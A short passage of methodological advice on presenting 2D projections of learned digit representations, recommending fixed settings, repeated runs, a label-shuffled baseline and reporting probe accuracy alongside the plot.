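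For a projection, the researcher should fix the settings in advance, show several runs with slightly altered data, and colour the same dots once by digit and once by slant. A copy with the digit labels shuffled would show readers what complete mixing looks like. The caption should give the probe's accuracy, because a plot can match the shuffled copy even when a probe can predict the digit from the codes.
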